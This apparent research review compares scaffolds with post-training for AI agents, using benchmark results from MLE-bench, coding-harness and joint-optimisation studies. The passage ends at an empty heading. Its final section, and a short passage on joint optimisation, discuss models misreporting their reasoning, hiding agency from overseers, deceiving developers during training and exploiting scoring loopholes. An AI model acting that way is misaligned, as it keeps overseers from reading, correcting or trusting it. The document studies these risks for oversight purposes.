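Stronger models gain less from scaffolds that prescribe how to do a job, at least in programming and machine learning. They still need a scaffold for anything that training can't put in the weights, such as access to a firm's systems, current private data and enforced limits on what the agent may do.

### The bitter lesson

The case against elaborate scaffolds usually starts from Rich Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (RL), describes a pattern that has repeated over 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a problem into a program, which helps at first, but progress then levels off and a method that relies on more computation overtakes theirs.

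Many chess researchers had tried to encode human understanding of the game, and were dismayed when a program based on massive search beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The same pattern followed in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained expert knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and deep learning later improved on both. Sutton says search and learning are the two methods that seem to keep improving as computation gets cheaper.

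Many scaffolds contain a designer's idea of how to do a job, such as planning first, trying several approaches and having another agent check the result. If the pattern holds, developers will train models to do these things unprompted, and the hand-written versions will add little. Some of this has already happened. ReAct prompted models to write down a thought before each action, whereas DeepSeek-R1 learned through RL to reason at length before answering.

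Backtracking, or abandoning a failed line of reasoning and returning to an earlier step, is a similar case. A scaffold can impose it, but *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) cites work by Cundy and Ermon that trained models to backtrack themselves. The paper adds that a model may need more reasoning steps to reproduce what its scaffold did. Training a model to carry out a procedure can therefore move the computation into the model's reasoning without removing it.

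### Agents that enter machine-learning competitions

*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026), from Apple and the Swiss university EPFL, is the most detailed test of this idea. It used 30 of the 75 competitions in MLE-bench, a benchmark in which agents enter past competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the best predictive model. Each run had one A100 processor and, in the main comparisons, 24 hours. The main measure was the share of competitions in which the agent's chosen entry would have won a medal. All the models were open, and most experiments used GLM 5.2.

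The researchers first tested how much direct access to a computer helps. In one arrangement, the model wrote a complete program in a single reply, and the scaffold ran it and returned any errors. In the other, the model could read files, run commands and debug its own work. Direct access made a larger difference than anything else they tested. GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 improved most, but the much smaller Gemma 4 31B also benefited.

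#### Search trees

The next experiment, on 29 competitions, added a search program that ran a series of these sessions and chose which earlier solution each new session should build on. One version always chose the latest solution, one chose the best so far, and one used a formula to balance promising solutions against neglected ones. The fourth started each session from scratch. Their average positions on the human leaderboards differed by at most 2.7 percentile points, a difference that could have been due to chance.

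The researchers then let GLM 5.2 run one continuous session and choose what to try. This minimal scaffold, which they call Malena, won medals in 59.4% of competitions, compared with 47.5% to 52.8% for the search programs.

Malena's advantage may not come only from this freedom, because it also had tools that the search sessions lacked. Some reported the remaining time and hardware use, and others ran jobs in the background. When the researchers removed both sets, Malena's medal rate fell to 50.6%, about the same as the search programs'. Removing only the background-job tools did not measurably lower the rate, so the drop probably came from losing the time and hardware reports. The model could direct its own search, but it still needed information from the scaffold to manage a 24-hour session. However, automatic reminders at four fixed times lowered the medal rate by 10.6 points.

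#### Teams of agents

Adding more agents didn't help either. The researchers tested this on 14 competitions of intermediate difficulty, again with GLM 5.2.

| Arrangement | Medal rate |
|---|---|
| One agent | 55.7% |
| One agent, encouraged to delegate to sub-agents | 45.2% |
| Three independent agents | 52.4% |
| Three agents that can message one another | 33.3% |

Delegation resembles the common split between a planner and the agents that carry out its plan. The 10.5-point drop with delegation could be chance, but the 22.4-point drop with messaging is too large to be chance. The three agents shared one machine, so they may have competed for its processor. The best entry from three independent agents was slightly better than the best from one agent, but the system was worse at identifying its best entry.

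#### Published systems

Finally, Brilliantov and colleagues compared Malena with four published scaffolds for machine-learning work. MLEvolve searches a tree of complete programs. In Arbor, a coordinator manages a tree of ideas and an executor tests them. AiScientist keeps written logs and can call sub-agents. ScienceFlow runs parallel workers. The table shows medal rates on all 30 competitions.

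| Model | Malena | Arbor | AiScientist | MLEvolve | ScienceFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 52.2% | 50.0% | – |
| GLM 5.2 | 62.5% | 45.8% | 47.1% | 39.2% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 44.4% | 50.0% | 45.6% | 26.7% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.8% | – | 20.0% | 22.2% | – |

No published scaffold was clearly better than Malena with any of the first three models. Arbor's lead with DeepSeek V4 Flash could be due to chance. Gemma, the weakest model, benefited from tree search. MLEvolve raised Gemma's average leaderboard position by 10.5 percentile points over Malena, although the difference in medals was too small to be certain.

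A smaller test on 40 scientific research tasks gave a similar result. With GLM 5.2, Malena beat the published state of the art on 21.7% of the tasks, and AiScientist did so on 17.5%. With Kimi K3, Malena did so on 26.7% and AiScientist on 27.1%.

Records of the runs suggest that a strong model manages without a search program by building on its earlier work. In a competition to identify individual whales from photographs, GLM 5.2 settled early on a two-stage design and spent most of the run improving one part at a time, for example by trying a different image model or a higher resolution. It could reuse its earlier code and trained models, whereas some search programs start again with each new candidate.

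Malena is the simplest scaffold, but it resends its growing record at every step, so its model calls with GLM 5.2 cost $12.12 per run, compared with $1.95 for AiScientist. Renting the processor for 24 hours cost more than either, at $24 to $85.

The researchers ran each 24-hour arrangement only three or four times per competition, so the results show more reliably that Malena is at least as good as its rivals than how much better it is. They built Malena themselves, but they fixed faults in the rival systems and tried other settings for them. An agent in these competitions can measure its progress by testing its predictions on held-back data. Directing a search is probably harder on tasks without such a score.

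### Has training replaced the scaffold?

Brilliantov and colleagues suggest an explanation they call "post-training ate the harness". Developers increasingly train models inside a coding-agent loop, rewarding them for planning, running and debugging code over many turns. This may teach models to search for solutions and recover from errors, behaviors that scaffolds used to provide. The researchers present this as a hypothesis for future work.

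The evidence comes from DeepSeek's V4 models. The preview versions did about equally well whether they wrote a program in one reply or worked directly on the computer. The final versions, which had similar base models but much more coding-agent training, did clearly better when they worked directly on the computer.

This suggests that training made the models better at using a computer. It doesn't show that training made search trees unnecessary, because the study didn't compare the benefit of a search tree before and after training. The *Harness-S* experiment described earlier came closer, because after training, a small model gained less from a scaffold chosen for each task.

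Other evidence fits the hypothesis but doesn't test its cause. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Wang (2026) varied the parts of one programming scaffold across four models. A planning step made weaker models more accurate, but for stronger ones it mainly saved money. Ready-made tools helped models that were poor at writing shell commands, while models that were good at it worked well with only a shell, at much lower cost.

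### Ramp's comparison of native and generic scaffolds

Ramp, an expense-management software company, ran programming models in their developers' own scaffolds and in a generic one that offered only a shell. The blog post *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (micjm, 2026) lists the three models whose performance dropped most in the generic scaffold and the three whose performance dropped least. The index in the table is a general measure of ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

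| Model | Index | Native scaffold | Generic scaffold | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 52.4% | 42.6% | −9.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42 | 70.4% | 60.6% | −9.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 35 | 64.4% | 55.4% | −9.0 |
| Muse Wonder | 41 | 58.6% | 57.8% | −0.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 62 | 73.4% | 73.0% | −0.4 |
| Opus 5.5 | 52 | 67.8% | 71.2% | +3.4 |

Across 13 models, micjm found that more able models tended to lose less. Ability accounted for about 30% of the variation in how much they lost. If the two were unrelated, a trend at least this strong would appear about 5% of the time (p = 0.051).

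Some of the changes are probably noise. Every score in the table is a multiple of 0.2%, which suggests 500 attempts per score. If those attempts were independent, chance would typically move the difference between two scores by about three points. The gain for Opus 5.5 could therefore easily be chance, but losses of nearly ten points are probably real, even though the table focuses on the extremes.

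It is less clear that ability explains those losses. GPT-6.1 Terra and Muse Wonder have almost the same index score, yet Terra lost 9.8 points and Muse Wonder lost 0.8. The two largest losses were for OpenAI models, while Fable and Opus both come from Anthropic. OpenAI may have trained its models more closely around its own tools, in which case the losses would reflect the overfitting to one scaffold described earlier. With only 13 models, a difference between developers could easily look like an effect of ability.

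Other comparisons found little average difference between scaffolds. In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) ran 80 programming tasks in native and neutral scaffolds. Opus 4.8 scored 1.25 points lower in the native scaffold and GPT-5.5 scored 1.25 points higher, but the margins of error were several times larger than these differences. In the native scaffold, Opus scored 9.0 points lower on repairs to existing software but 23.7 points higher on contest problems. Arjmandi chose to divide the tasks this way after seeing the data, so this pattern needs another test.

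A larger study at Shandong University used nearly 500 tasks and five models. Dickson (2026) reports in *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost* that the most elaborate and the simplest scaffolds had success rates equivalent to within five points, although a third scaffold did worse. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching scaffolds changed whether an agent solved a task about as often as rerunning the same scaffold did.

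Scaffolds with similar success rates can still differ widely in cost and token use. In the Shandong study, the cost per task varied up to threefold between scaffolds with the same model. Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found that tokens per solved task differed by up to a factor of 40, while success rates differed by at most eight points.

### Could future models be scaffolds?

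Alex Zhang (2026) argues in *Language Models will be Scaffolds* that the systems people call language models will soon be what they now call scaffolds. Before the term came to mean neural networks, it meant any probabilistic function from text to text, and a scaffold containing a neural network fits that definition. Zhang thinks current networks can do much more than people get from them, so new ways of using them could bring large gains without expensive training.

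Zhang's own example is the Recursive Language Model, which places a neural network in an interactive programming session where it can write code that calls the network again. It is meant to handle inputs, outputs and reasoning of almost unlimited length for any task.

This is compatible with the bitter lesson. Sutton objects to building in human discoveries about a problem, not to running code outside a neural network, and search is one of the two methods he recommends. A scaffold that prescribes how to enter a Kaggle competition contains human knowledge that a better model may not need, but one that lets a model call itself on any task gives it a general way to use more computation. Zhang also expects to train networks to work in such scaffolds. Zhang's essay is a forecast, however, and includes no experiment on whether a general scaffold keeps its advantage as models improve.

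### What has to come from outside the weights

A stronger model may write better database queries, but it still needs a connection to the database. Ramp's *Why We Built Our Own Background Agent* describes a programming agent that can run tests, read monitoring data from live systems and check web pages visually. Each session gets its own virtual machine with the software a Ramp engineer would have. Ramp wanted the agent to be limited only by the model's intelligence, not by missing tools or information.

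Training could store some of a firm's private data in the weights, but not current data such as this morning's account balance. Hard limits such as the expense agent's hook are also still necessary. The software company Modular notes in its handbook that a model upgrade reduces some mistakes but doesn't replace permissions or verification.

### A benefit that may rise and then fall

The results with small models seem to conflict with those from the machine-learning competitions. In the cost study by Yang and colleagues, a tailored scaffold helped the more capable small models most, and Ministral, the weakest, still failed most tasks. In the competitions, only the weakest model benefited from tree search.

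But the two studies' results don't contradict each other. Gemma 4 26B did best among the small models that Yang and colleagues tested, and the slightly larger Gemma 4 31B was the weakest model in the competition table. The first study therefore shows the benefit of scaffolding rising with ability up to about Gemma's level, and the second shows it falling above that level. The studies used different tasks and scaffolds, so their results don't form a single curve.

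A simple model shows why the benefit might rise and then fall. Suppose a task requires a procedure that the scaffold can supply. Let d be the chance that the model works out the procedure unaided, and f the chance that it carries out the procedure correctly once it has it. Its success rate is df without the scaffold and f with it, so the scaffold adds

$$f - df = f(1-d)$$

The table uses invented numbers.

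| Model | Finds the procedure (d) | Carries it out (f) | Without scaffold | With scaffold | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10% | 20% | 2% | 20% | 18 |
| Middling | 40% | 80% | 32% | 80% | 48 |
| Strong | 95% | 98% | 93% | 98% | 5 |

The weak model can't make much use of the procedure, and the strong one hardly needs it. If the scaffold instead supplies something the model can't work out, such as an approval code, d is zero for every model, so the gain equals f, which keeps rising with ability.

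Where the peak falls should also depend on the task, because a model that needs no help with a short repair may still need it on a longer or less familiar job. In an account of its own engineering, Anthropic reports that scaffold design has a substantial effect on programming sessions that last for hours, and describes using separate agents to plan, write and evaluate whole applications. On the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) found that control code designed for the benchmark still helped GPT-5.6 Sol.

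To test whether the benefit of scaffolding rises and falls, researchers could compare saved copies of one model from successive stages of post-training, or models of many sizes from one family. They would run each model on the same tasks, with the same data and permissions, in three scaffolds: a minimal one, one with a hand-written procedure, and one optimised for that model. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) addresses part of this question by studying how much different weak models gain from scaffolds that stronger models build for them.

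The tasks would need to vary in difficulty, because a model that already scores 95% can gain at most five points from any scaffold. Each combination would also need enough repeated runs to distinguish a gain of a few points from chance. If the explanation is right, the models that gain most on hard tasks should be stronger than those that gain most on easy ones. If the gain shrinks steadily as models get stronger at every level of difficulty, the apparent rise among small models probably came from comparing different studies.

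## What is gained by combining the two?

In small models, combining the two methods has usually raised scores by two to ten points over the better method alone. Fine-tuning alone would probably not reach the same scores with equal compute. Scaffold optimisation alone might, but none of the studies below tested it with an equal budget.

### Three ways to combine them

A developer can alternate between the two methods by improving the scaffold, training the model in it, and then improving the scaffold again for the trained model. BetterTogether (2024), an early version of this approach, alternated supervised fine-tuning with prompt optimisation.

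A simpler approach is to design a good scaffold, keep it fixed, and train the model inside it.

A developer can also use a scaffold temporarily. The scaffold helps the model produce better work, the developer trains the model on that work, and the model then does the task without the scaffold. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed an ambitious form of this, called iterated amplification and distillation. A person working with several copies of a model solves problems that one copy could not, a new model learns to reproduce the results, and the cycle repeats with the new model. Context distillation, described earlier, is a simpler form that uses a single prompt as the scaffold and runs the cycle once.

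### Fast-Slow Training

Fast-Slow Training, which Tiwari and colleagues introduced, alternates GEPA's prompt search with reinforcement learning (RL). The prompts are the "fast" part, because they can change at once, and the weights are the "slow" part. The loop works as follows:

1. The system collects the tasks for the next six training steps.
2. GEPA tests prompts on these tasks with the current model, and keeps four or eight that do well on different tasks.
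3. The model attempts each task eight times, with the attempts divided equally among the prompts.
4. RL compares all the attempts at a task as one group, whichever prompt they used, and updates the weights.
5. After six steps the loop starts again, and GEPA revises its prompts for the updated model.

The prompts can supply the first successes that RL needs. Tiwari and colleagues showed this with a puzzle in which the model must find a path through a network. The starting point has 25 branches, and only one leads to the destination. RL alone earned almost no reward for about 250 steps. Fast-Slow Training began to improve around step 50, because GEPA could identify where a path had failed and write advice about it.

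The table shows the main results for Qwen3-8B. In CodeIO, the model predicts a program's output. HoVer-hard is a difficult version of the fact-checking task in the GEPA study.

| Method | CodeIO | HoVer-hard |
|---|---|---|
| Original model and prompt | 22.8% | 2.6% |
| Prompt optimisation alone | 30.2% | 10.1% |
| RL alone | 41.4% | 19.7% |
| Prompt optimisation once, then RL | 41.5% | 19.3% |
| Fast-Slow Training | 43.7% | 22.9% |

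On both tasks, Fast-Slow Training reached RL's best score in a third as many steps. On Polaris, a set of mathematics problems, RL needed 1.4 times as many steps as Fast-Slow Training to reach that score.

#### How high are the ceilings?

The researchers also estimated where each run would level off, by fitting the curve

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here R is the score after an amount of training C, R₀ is the starting score, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the amount of training at which the score has risen halfway to the ceiling, and B sets how steeply it rises. The fitted ceilings for Fast-Slow Training and RL were 47.4% and 43.0% on CodeIO, 49.2% and 46.4% on Polaris, and 25.0% and 17.3% on HoVer-hard.

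The HoVer-hard estimate probably exaggerates the difference. RL's best measured score there, 19.7%, is above its estimated ceiling. The best of many noisy measurements tends to be too high, but the measured gap of 3.2 points is less than half the fitted gap of 7.7.

#### Smaller changes to the weights

At the same accuracy, the combined method produced up to 70% less KL divergence from the original model than RL did. In mathematics, the two methods produced about the same divergence. Prompts added little there, possibly because the base model was poor at following instructions.

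Training can change the weights less because the prompt supplies part of the new skill. In a separate test on CodeIO, the combined system scored 43.1%. Without the evolved prompts, its weights scored only 25.1%, compared with 38.1% for the RL-trained weights. A firm that used this method would therefore have to keep the prompt and the weights together.

The smaller change seems to leave the model better able to learn. Tiwari and colleagues took models trained on mathematics and gave them ordinary RL on HoVer-hard. The model previously trained with RL fell to about 0% within 40 steps and stayed there, while the one trained with Fast-Slow Training learned almost as well as an untrained model. When the earlier training was in physics, the gap was smaller, with final scores of 19.9% and 24.2% respectively.

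Another experiment changed the task every 200 steps, from HoVer to CodeIO to physics. RL barely improved on CodeIO and scored 20.4% on it at the end of the run, compared with 40.6% for Fast-Slow Training. Optimising the prompt once at the start of each task raised RL's score to 34.2%, so most of the benefit came from having a suitable prompt at all. Every method's HoVer score stayed at 44 to 46%, so the advantage in this experiment was in learning new tasks, not in avoiding catastrophic forgetting.

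#### What the loop costs

Counting only training steps understates how much compute Fast-Slow Training uses, because GEPA needs its own rollouts. These increased the rollouts per step by 45% on CodeIO, 48% on HoVer-hard and 18% on Polaris. Even so, Fast-Slow Training matched RL's best score with 51% fewer rollouts on CodeIO and HoVer-hard, and 16% fewer on Polaris. Calls to the model that rewrites the prompts cost less than $10 per training run.

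On CodeIO, the number of steps fell to a third, but each step took 329 seconds instead of 163, so the total time fell by only about a third.

### Searching over code as well as prompts

*WHALE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) extended alternation from prompts to the scaffold's code. The system first trains the model on its own correct attempts, for 0.6 of a pass through the data. It then runs six rounds of Meta-Harness, the scaffold optimiser described earlier, with Claude Opus 4.7 writing three new scaffolds per round. The models were small, with 2 billion weights for the search and mathematics tasks and 4 billion for chess.

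| Task | Scaffold only | Weights only | Weights and prompts | WHALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need a Wikipedia search | 38.29% | 38.27% | 35.34% | 48.34% |
| Competition mathematics | 0.42% | 15.42% | 17.92% | 24.79% |
| Chess puzzles | 19.82% | 22.17% | 25.68% | 29.83% |

The "weights and prompts" column is for an imitation of Fast-Slow Training that uses WHALE's own training and search methods. It shows the value of searching over code but does not test the original method.

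On the search questions, the two methods fixed different problems. With scaffold optimisation, the share of runs that found a document containing the answer rose from 27% to 61%. Training had little effect on that share, but it made the model better at picking out the answer once it had the document.

One question was where the husband of the explorer Octavie Coudreau was born. The original scaffold allowed two turns. The model used the first to find the husband's name and the second to search for his birthplace, so the run ended before it could answer. WHALE's scaffold allowed four turns and included an instruction to search for a missing fact instead of repeating a query. With this scaffold, the trained model found the answer, Sonnac, in all eight attempts.

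In mathematics, scaffold optimisation helped very little until the model had some training. The untrained model hit its token limit in 96% of answers, and no scaffold fixed this. After the first round of training, a short scaffold search raised the share of answers in a readable form by 3.5 points, while a search ten times as long on the untrained model raised it by only 0.6 points.

WHALE's advantage may be smaller in practice. The model trained by itself had to use the original search scaffold, which returned a single passage cut to 200 tokens. A developer would normally fix such an obvious weakness before training. The researchers also used the test questions to choose each method's best point, which makes all the scores somewhat too high.

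### A result with no weights-only comparison

In *SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026), an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 decided when to edit the scaffold and when to train the model, GPT-OSS-120B. In all three tasks, it edited the scaffold until progress stalled, then switched to training.

| Task | Initial system | Scaffold only | Scaffold and weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the charge in a legal case (LawBench) | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% |
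| Writing a fast program for a graphics processor | 0.105 | 0.120 | 1.475 |
| Removing noise from genetic data | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 |

Higher scores are better in every row. The study has no results for training alone, so it can't show that the combination does better. On the processor task, scaffold edits achieved very little, and training might have done as well without them. The LawBench score is also doubtful, because the training attempts ran against the test cases.

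Training can help discover a solution that could then be moved into the scaffold. In the genetic example from Hebbar and colleagues, the model added two lines of code after training that round the results to non-negative whole numbers. The scaffold search never found this step, but a programmer could now paste the same two lines into the scaffold. This casts doubt on their conclusion that training teaches the model things no scaffold could.

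Optimising the model and the scaffold together can also create a risk particular to combined systems. Both are optimised for the same score, and each adapts to the other's current behaviour. If the scoring has a loophole, the scaffold may make it easier for the model to exploit, and training may then reinforce that behaviour. The finished system could score well but fail when either the model or the scaffold changes.

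### Why the order matters

A rule that helps an early version of a model can hold back a later one. *VACE* (Qi, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that must answer after a single document search. Training may teach the model to reason well about several documents, but the rule still stops it after one search. The rule also limits what the model can learn, because no training run includes a second search.

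The same could happen to the expense agent. Suppose the original model often put claims in the wrong category, so the firm told it to ask employees to confirm the category of every claim. After training, the model may categorise claims well but still ask each time. The firm would have to reconsider the instruction to get the full benefit of the training.

Results from Fast-Slow Training show that prompts and weights become fitted to each other. On HoVer-hard, the combined system scored 21.2% with its own prompt but 17.9% with a prompt that GEPA had optimised for the original model. Running GEPA after RL had finished gave 19.3%. Less frequent prompt updates also lowered the score on CodeIO, from 42.8% when GEPA ran every six steps to 39.9% when it ran every 48.

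WHALE shows the same pattern for whole scaffolds. Completing all the training before starting the scaffold search gave 43.0% on the search questions and 15.6% in mathematics, well below the 48.3% and 24.8% from alternating between the two. Shortening each training phase to 0.2 of a pass raised the scores to 50.1% and 28.3%. But when Kim, Lee and colleagues also cut each scaffold search to two rounds, the mathematics score reached only 16.7%. The search accepted a scaffold that had done well by luck, and the model then adapted to it.

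#### Checking each new rule

VACE adds a check against bad scaffold revisions. After a block of RL, an optimiser reads the model's failed runs and proposes a change to the scaffold. The newly trained model then attempts the same validation tasks with the old scaffold and the new one. VACE adopts the change only if the new scaffold scores higher, and training continues with whichever scaffold was kept.

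Qi and colleagues tested this on Qwen3.5-9B. OfficeQA asks questions about documents, and AutomationBench consists of business tasks with partial credit.

| Method | OfficeQA | AutomationBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original system | 32.11% | 50.26% |
| Scaffold only | 35.28% | 61.62% |
| Weights only | 38.83% | 66.10% |
| Scaffold first, then weights | 40.67% | 65.35% |
| Alternating without the check | 40.67% | 68.25% |
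| VACE | 45.26% | 75.19% |

Of the 44 changes the optimiser proposed, 17 lowered the validation score and two left it unchanged. One would have cut the OfficeQA score from 60% to 49%, a loss of six of the 53 validation tasks. Smaller drops could easily be due to chance, so the number of harmful proposals may be well below 17. VACE can also accept a useless change by chance, because it accepts any improvement in the score, however small.

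The benefit of the check itself is uncertain. VACE's lead over alternation without the check is about five of OfficeQA's 109 test questions, and the researchers trained each system only once. They also did not directly test whether old rules held the model back. That would require pairing saved copies of the model with scaffolds from different stages, which they suggest as future work.

### Training inside a fixed scaffold

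A developer who does not want to alternate still has to choose a scaffold before training. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, studied this choice in ALFWorld, the simulated household described earlier. They trained agents with RL in three scaffolds:

- **Sparse:** one line of description for each tool, and the plain text of what the agent observes.
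- **Middle:** the same, plus a list at every step of the tools that would work in the current situation.
- **Rich:** the same list, with fuller tool descriptions and a reminder of what the agent is carrying.

Richer scaffolds helped even without training, and helped the more capable models most. In their abstract for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Kim, Choi and colleagues report that training the smaller model worked only with an informative scaffold.

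Agents trained in the sparse scaffold could do about as well on familiar tasks as agents trained with more information, but they did worse when the tools changed substantially. During training, an agent moved to a drawer with the call `Go(receptacle="drawer 1")`. A mild change renamed the tools and their arguments. A larger one merged the 13 tools into five, so the same move became `ReceptacleControl(action="navigate_to", target="drawer 1")`. Under the larger change, the success rate of the sparse-scaffold agents dropped sharply, while the better-informed agents adapted much better. One likely reason is that the better-informed agents had learned to use the tool descriptions, while the others had memorised the calls.

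The researchers also tested agents on kinds of task that were easier or harder than those in training, and found that informative scaffolds helped on these too. Adding the richer scaffold only after training recovered little of the benefit. This agrees with WHALE's finding that searching for a scaffold after all the training helps less than searching during it.

The agents got their list of usable tools from the simulator, which determines exactly which actions are possible. Many real systems lack this information. A firm can provide a similar list where its software already tracks the state of a task, such as whether a claim is ready to submit. Elsewhere it would have to rely on better tool descriptions, and the study does not show that these alone would help as much.

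### Training the model to work without the scaffold

For EvoIn, Dou and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 design an improved scaffold for each of 23 kinds of task, most involving long documents. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B then did the tasks in these scaffolds. The researchers kept only fully correct runs, and another model rewrote them to remove references to the improved scaffolds. Software replayed the rewritten runs in the original scaffold to confirm that they still worked. The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen on 12,035 of these runs.

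The table shows the share of tasks fully solved in the original scaffold. Each training set had the same number of runs.

| Source of the training runs | Familiar kinds of task | Unfamiliar benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 35.96% | 18.99% |
| Original scaffold | 37.83% | 18.36% |
| Improved scaffolds, not rewritten | 45.00% | 19.67% |
| Improved scaffolds, rewritten | 46.83% | 28.20% |

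Training on successful runs from the original scaffold helped little, so most of the gain came from what the improved scaffolds had added. Some, for example, had the agent check a document's length, then read it in full if it was short or search it if it was long. Rewriting made little difference on familiar tasks but accounted for nearly all of the gain on unfamiliar ones.

Stronger models did much of this work. When Qwen designed the scaffolds and rewrote the runs itself, its score rose to 42.04% on familiar tasks but did not improve on unfamiliar ones. That version also had only about half as many runs to train on.

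Moving a scaffold into the weights does not necessarily preserve all of its benefit. Tiwari and colleagues trained a model to behave without an evolved prompt as it did with one, giving it no reward for correct answers. On HoVer, this model did better than the prompt alone but levelled off well below Fast-Slow Training. Moving a scaffold into the weights makes most sense when a firm wants shorter prompts or expects to change scaffolds.

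### Would the same compute do as well on one method?

Fast-Slow Training has the best evidence that combining the two beats RL alone. The combined system reached RL's best score in fewer rollouts, even counting those used by GEPA, and then went higher. RL alone ran until its score levelled off or for 1,500 steps, so more training would probably not have closed the gap. The combined system's advantage also did not come just from doing more prompt search. On HoVer-hard, a single prompt search before RL did no better when it had the whole budget that GEPA used during a 300-step run.

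Running GEPA once after RL takes less compute than Fast-Slow Training but achieves only part of its improvement over RL alone. On HoVer-hard, it raised the score from 16.4% to 19.3%, more than half of the way to Fast-Slow Training's 21.2%. On CodeIO, it raised the score from 38.1% to 39.3%, about a quarter of the way to Fast-Slow Training's 43.1%.

WHALE's combined approach also needed fewer rollouts than training the weights alone. On the search questions, it passed the best weights-only score after at most a third of the rollouts that training alone had needed, and in mathematics after about two thirds. These counts exclude the use of Claude Opus 4.7 to write the scaffolds. Each rollout also counts equally, although a scaffold that allows more turns can make each one take more compute, both in training and in later use.

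The comparison with scaffold optimisation alone is much less fair. On the search questions, the scaffold-only system used about 31,000 rollouts, while WHALE used about 382,000 to reach its best score. A longer or broader scaffold search might have closed some of the gap in scores there, but probably not in mathematics, where the untrained model rarely finished an answer. VACE likewise had the full allowances for both training and scaffolding, while each single method had only one.

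A fair test would compare training alone, scaffold optimisation alone and the combination on the same dollar budget, starting each from a scaffold that a competent developer would use.

Until someone runs that test, a firm can reduce its risk by starting with a short scaffold search, as Kim, Lee and colleagues recommend. On their search questions, the scaffold search used about 6% as many rollouts as training and matched its best result. If the search stalls because the model can't do some part of the task, the firm can train it briefly and search again.

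## Which is easier for people to oversee?

A scaffold is easier to oversee than trained weights because people can read, test and undo each edit separately. But they can see the model's reasoning only if the model writes it down, and better models can do more reasoning without writing.

*Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, in which the British government's AI Security Institute introduces its report, divides oversight into auditing models before release, monitoring them during use and investigating incidents afterwards. At each stage, people can examine different things in a scaffold than in a model's weights.

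### The case for putting agency in the scaffold

In December 2023 Owen Cotton-Barratt argued that agents look much safer if their agency comes from scaffolding than if it comes from fine-tuning. Agency here means pursuing goals by making plans and carrying them out. The argument is conceptual and includes no experiments, and Cotton-Barratt noted that it came from someone who did not work directly with language models. It runs as follows:

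1. A model that has only learned to predict text is not much of an agent. If a system built from it behaves like one, the agency must have come from somewhere.
2. One possible source is imitation, because the model learned from text by people who were pursuing goals. Cotton-Barratt thought this mattered little, since imitation is unlikely to produce especially competent agents unless someone tries hard to get them.
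3. Another is selection. Fine-tuning a system to succeed at large tasks favours whatever leads to success, and planning towards goals helps with most tasks. The result may be an agent whose goals nobody chose or understands.
4. Agency can also come from an explicit scaffold. A prompt states a goal, the model writes a plan, and code turns the plan into further prompts with their own sub-goals.
5. With an explicit scaffold, the goals and plans are in ordinary language. People can read them, and can change what the agent aims for by editing the text.

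Cotton-Barratt concluded that high-level agency should come from the scaffold as far as possible. Fine-tuning should encourage local virtues, such as honest and helpful answers to individual questions, but shouldn't select for success at large tasks in the outside world.

In an explicit scaffold for the expense agent, one call to the model might write the plan "check the amount, find an approval code, submit the claim", and later calls would carry out each step. A reviewer could change the second step to "ask the manager for approval". If the firm instead used reinforcement learning (RL) to reward the number of claims accepted, the model might learn to favour whatever got claims accepted, and that preference would not be written down anywhere.

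The argument also depends on a limit of language models. A model produces each token in a single pass through its network. Cotton-Barratt argued that a pass can recall plenty of stored knowledge but do little new thinking, so the model has to write out a long chain of thought as text. For example, a model would almost never find the remainder of a 352-digit number divided by a 219-digit one in a single pass.

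#### Cotton-Barratt's own cautions

Scaffolding does not always make an agent transparent. If the agency comes mainly from training, the model may have an incentive to misreport its thoughts, which makes its readable plans less trustworthy. Even if the plans are honest, there could be too many for people to read, so some oversight would have to be automated.

Searching for a better scaffold can also hide agency, because the search might find a scaffold that pursues a goal without stating it in any of the messages between its parts. Cotton-Barratt was concerned about this for heavy automated search on one task or a narrow group of tasks, but saw little danger in testing scaffolds on a wide variety of tasks.

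### Objections from 2023

One commenter thought the division into scaffolding and fine-tuning was too coarse, because each includes techniques with very different properties. Suppose developers fine-tune a model to suggest mathematical proofs and then verify each proof with Lean, a program that checks every step. The model's inner workings hardly matter, because a wrong proof will fail the check. Cotton-Barratt agreed that such uses differ from fine-tuning a system to be an agent. The objection limits the argument but doesn't refute it, since readable plans matter most where nobody can fully check the result, as with an agent that runs part of a business.

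Another commenter questioned the view that imitation matters little, arguing that a model that imitates people could become at least as capable as the most competent of them, and that competent people can do great harm when they gain power. The criticism is reasonable, but it concerns the danger of such agents more than how easily people could read their plans.

#### Christiano's post and a reply

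Earlier in 2023, Paul Christiano wrote that language-model agents are an unusually safe way to build powerful AI, because their parts solve tasks people understand and exchange results in a form people can follow. Good scaffolding would also let developers reach a given level of ability with weaker models, which he expected to be less likely to deceive their developers during training.

A commenter replied that this did not describe real systems, because training already rewarded short answers, which pushed models to plan internally instead of in readable steps. The commenter expected developers to train agents end to end in complicated environments, and considered that one of the worst routes for safety.

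Christiano answered that models still did much better when they wrote out their reasoning, and that they had learned to do this by copying people. Christiano thought that training agents end to end would make at most a marginal difference to their performance, and that the trained agents would still use steps that looked understandable.

The commenter was right about the direction of development, and Christiano underestimated how much RL would improve performance. But models trained with RL still write reasoning that people can usually follow, as Christiano expected.

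#### The answer to the bitter lesson

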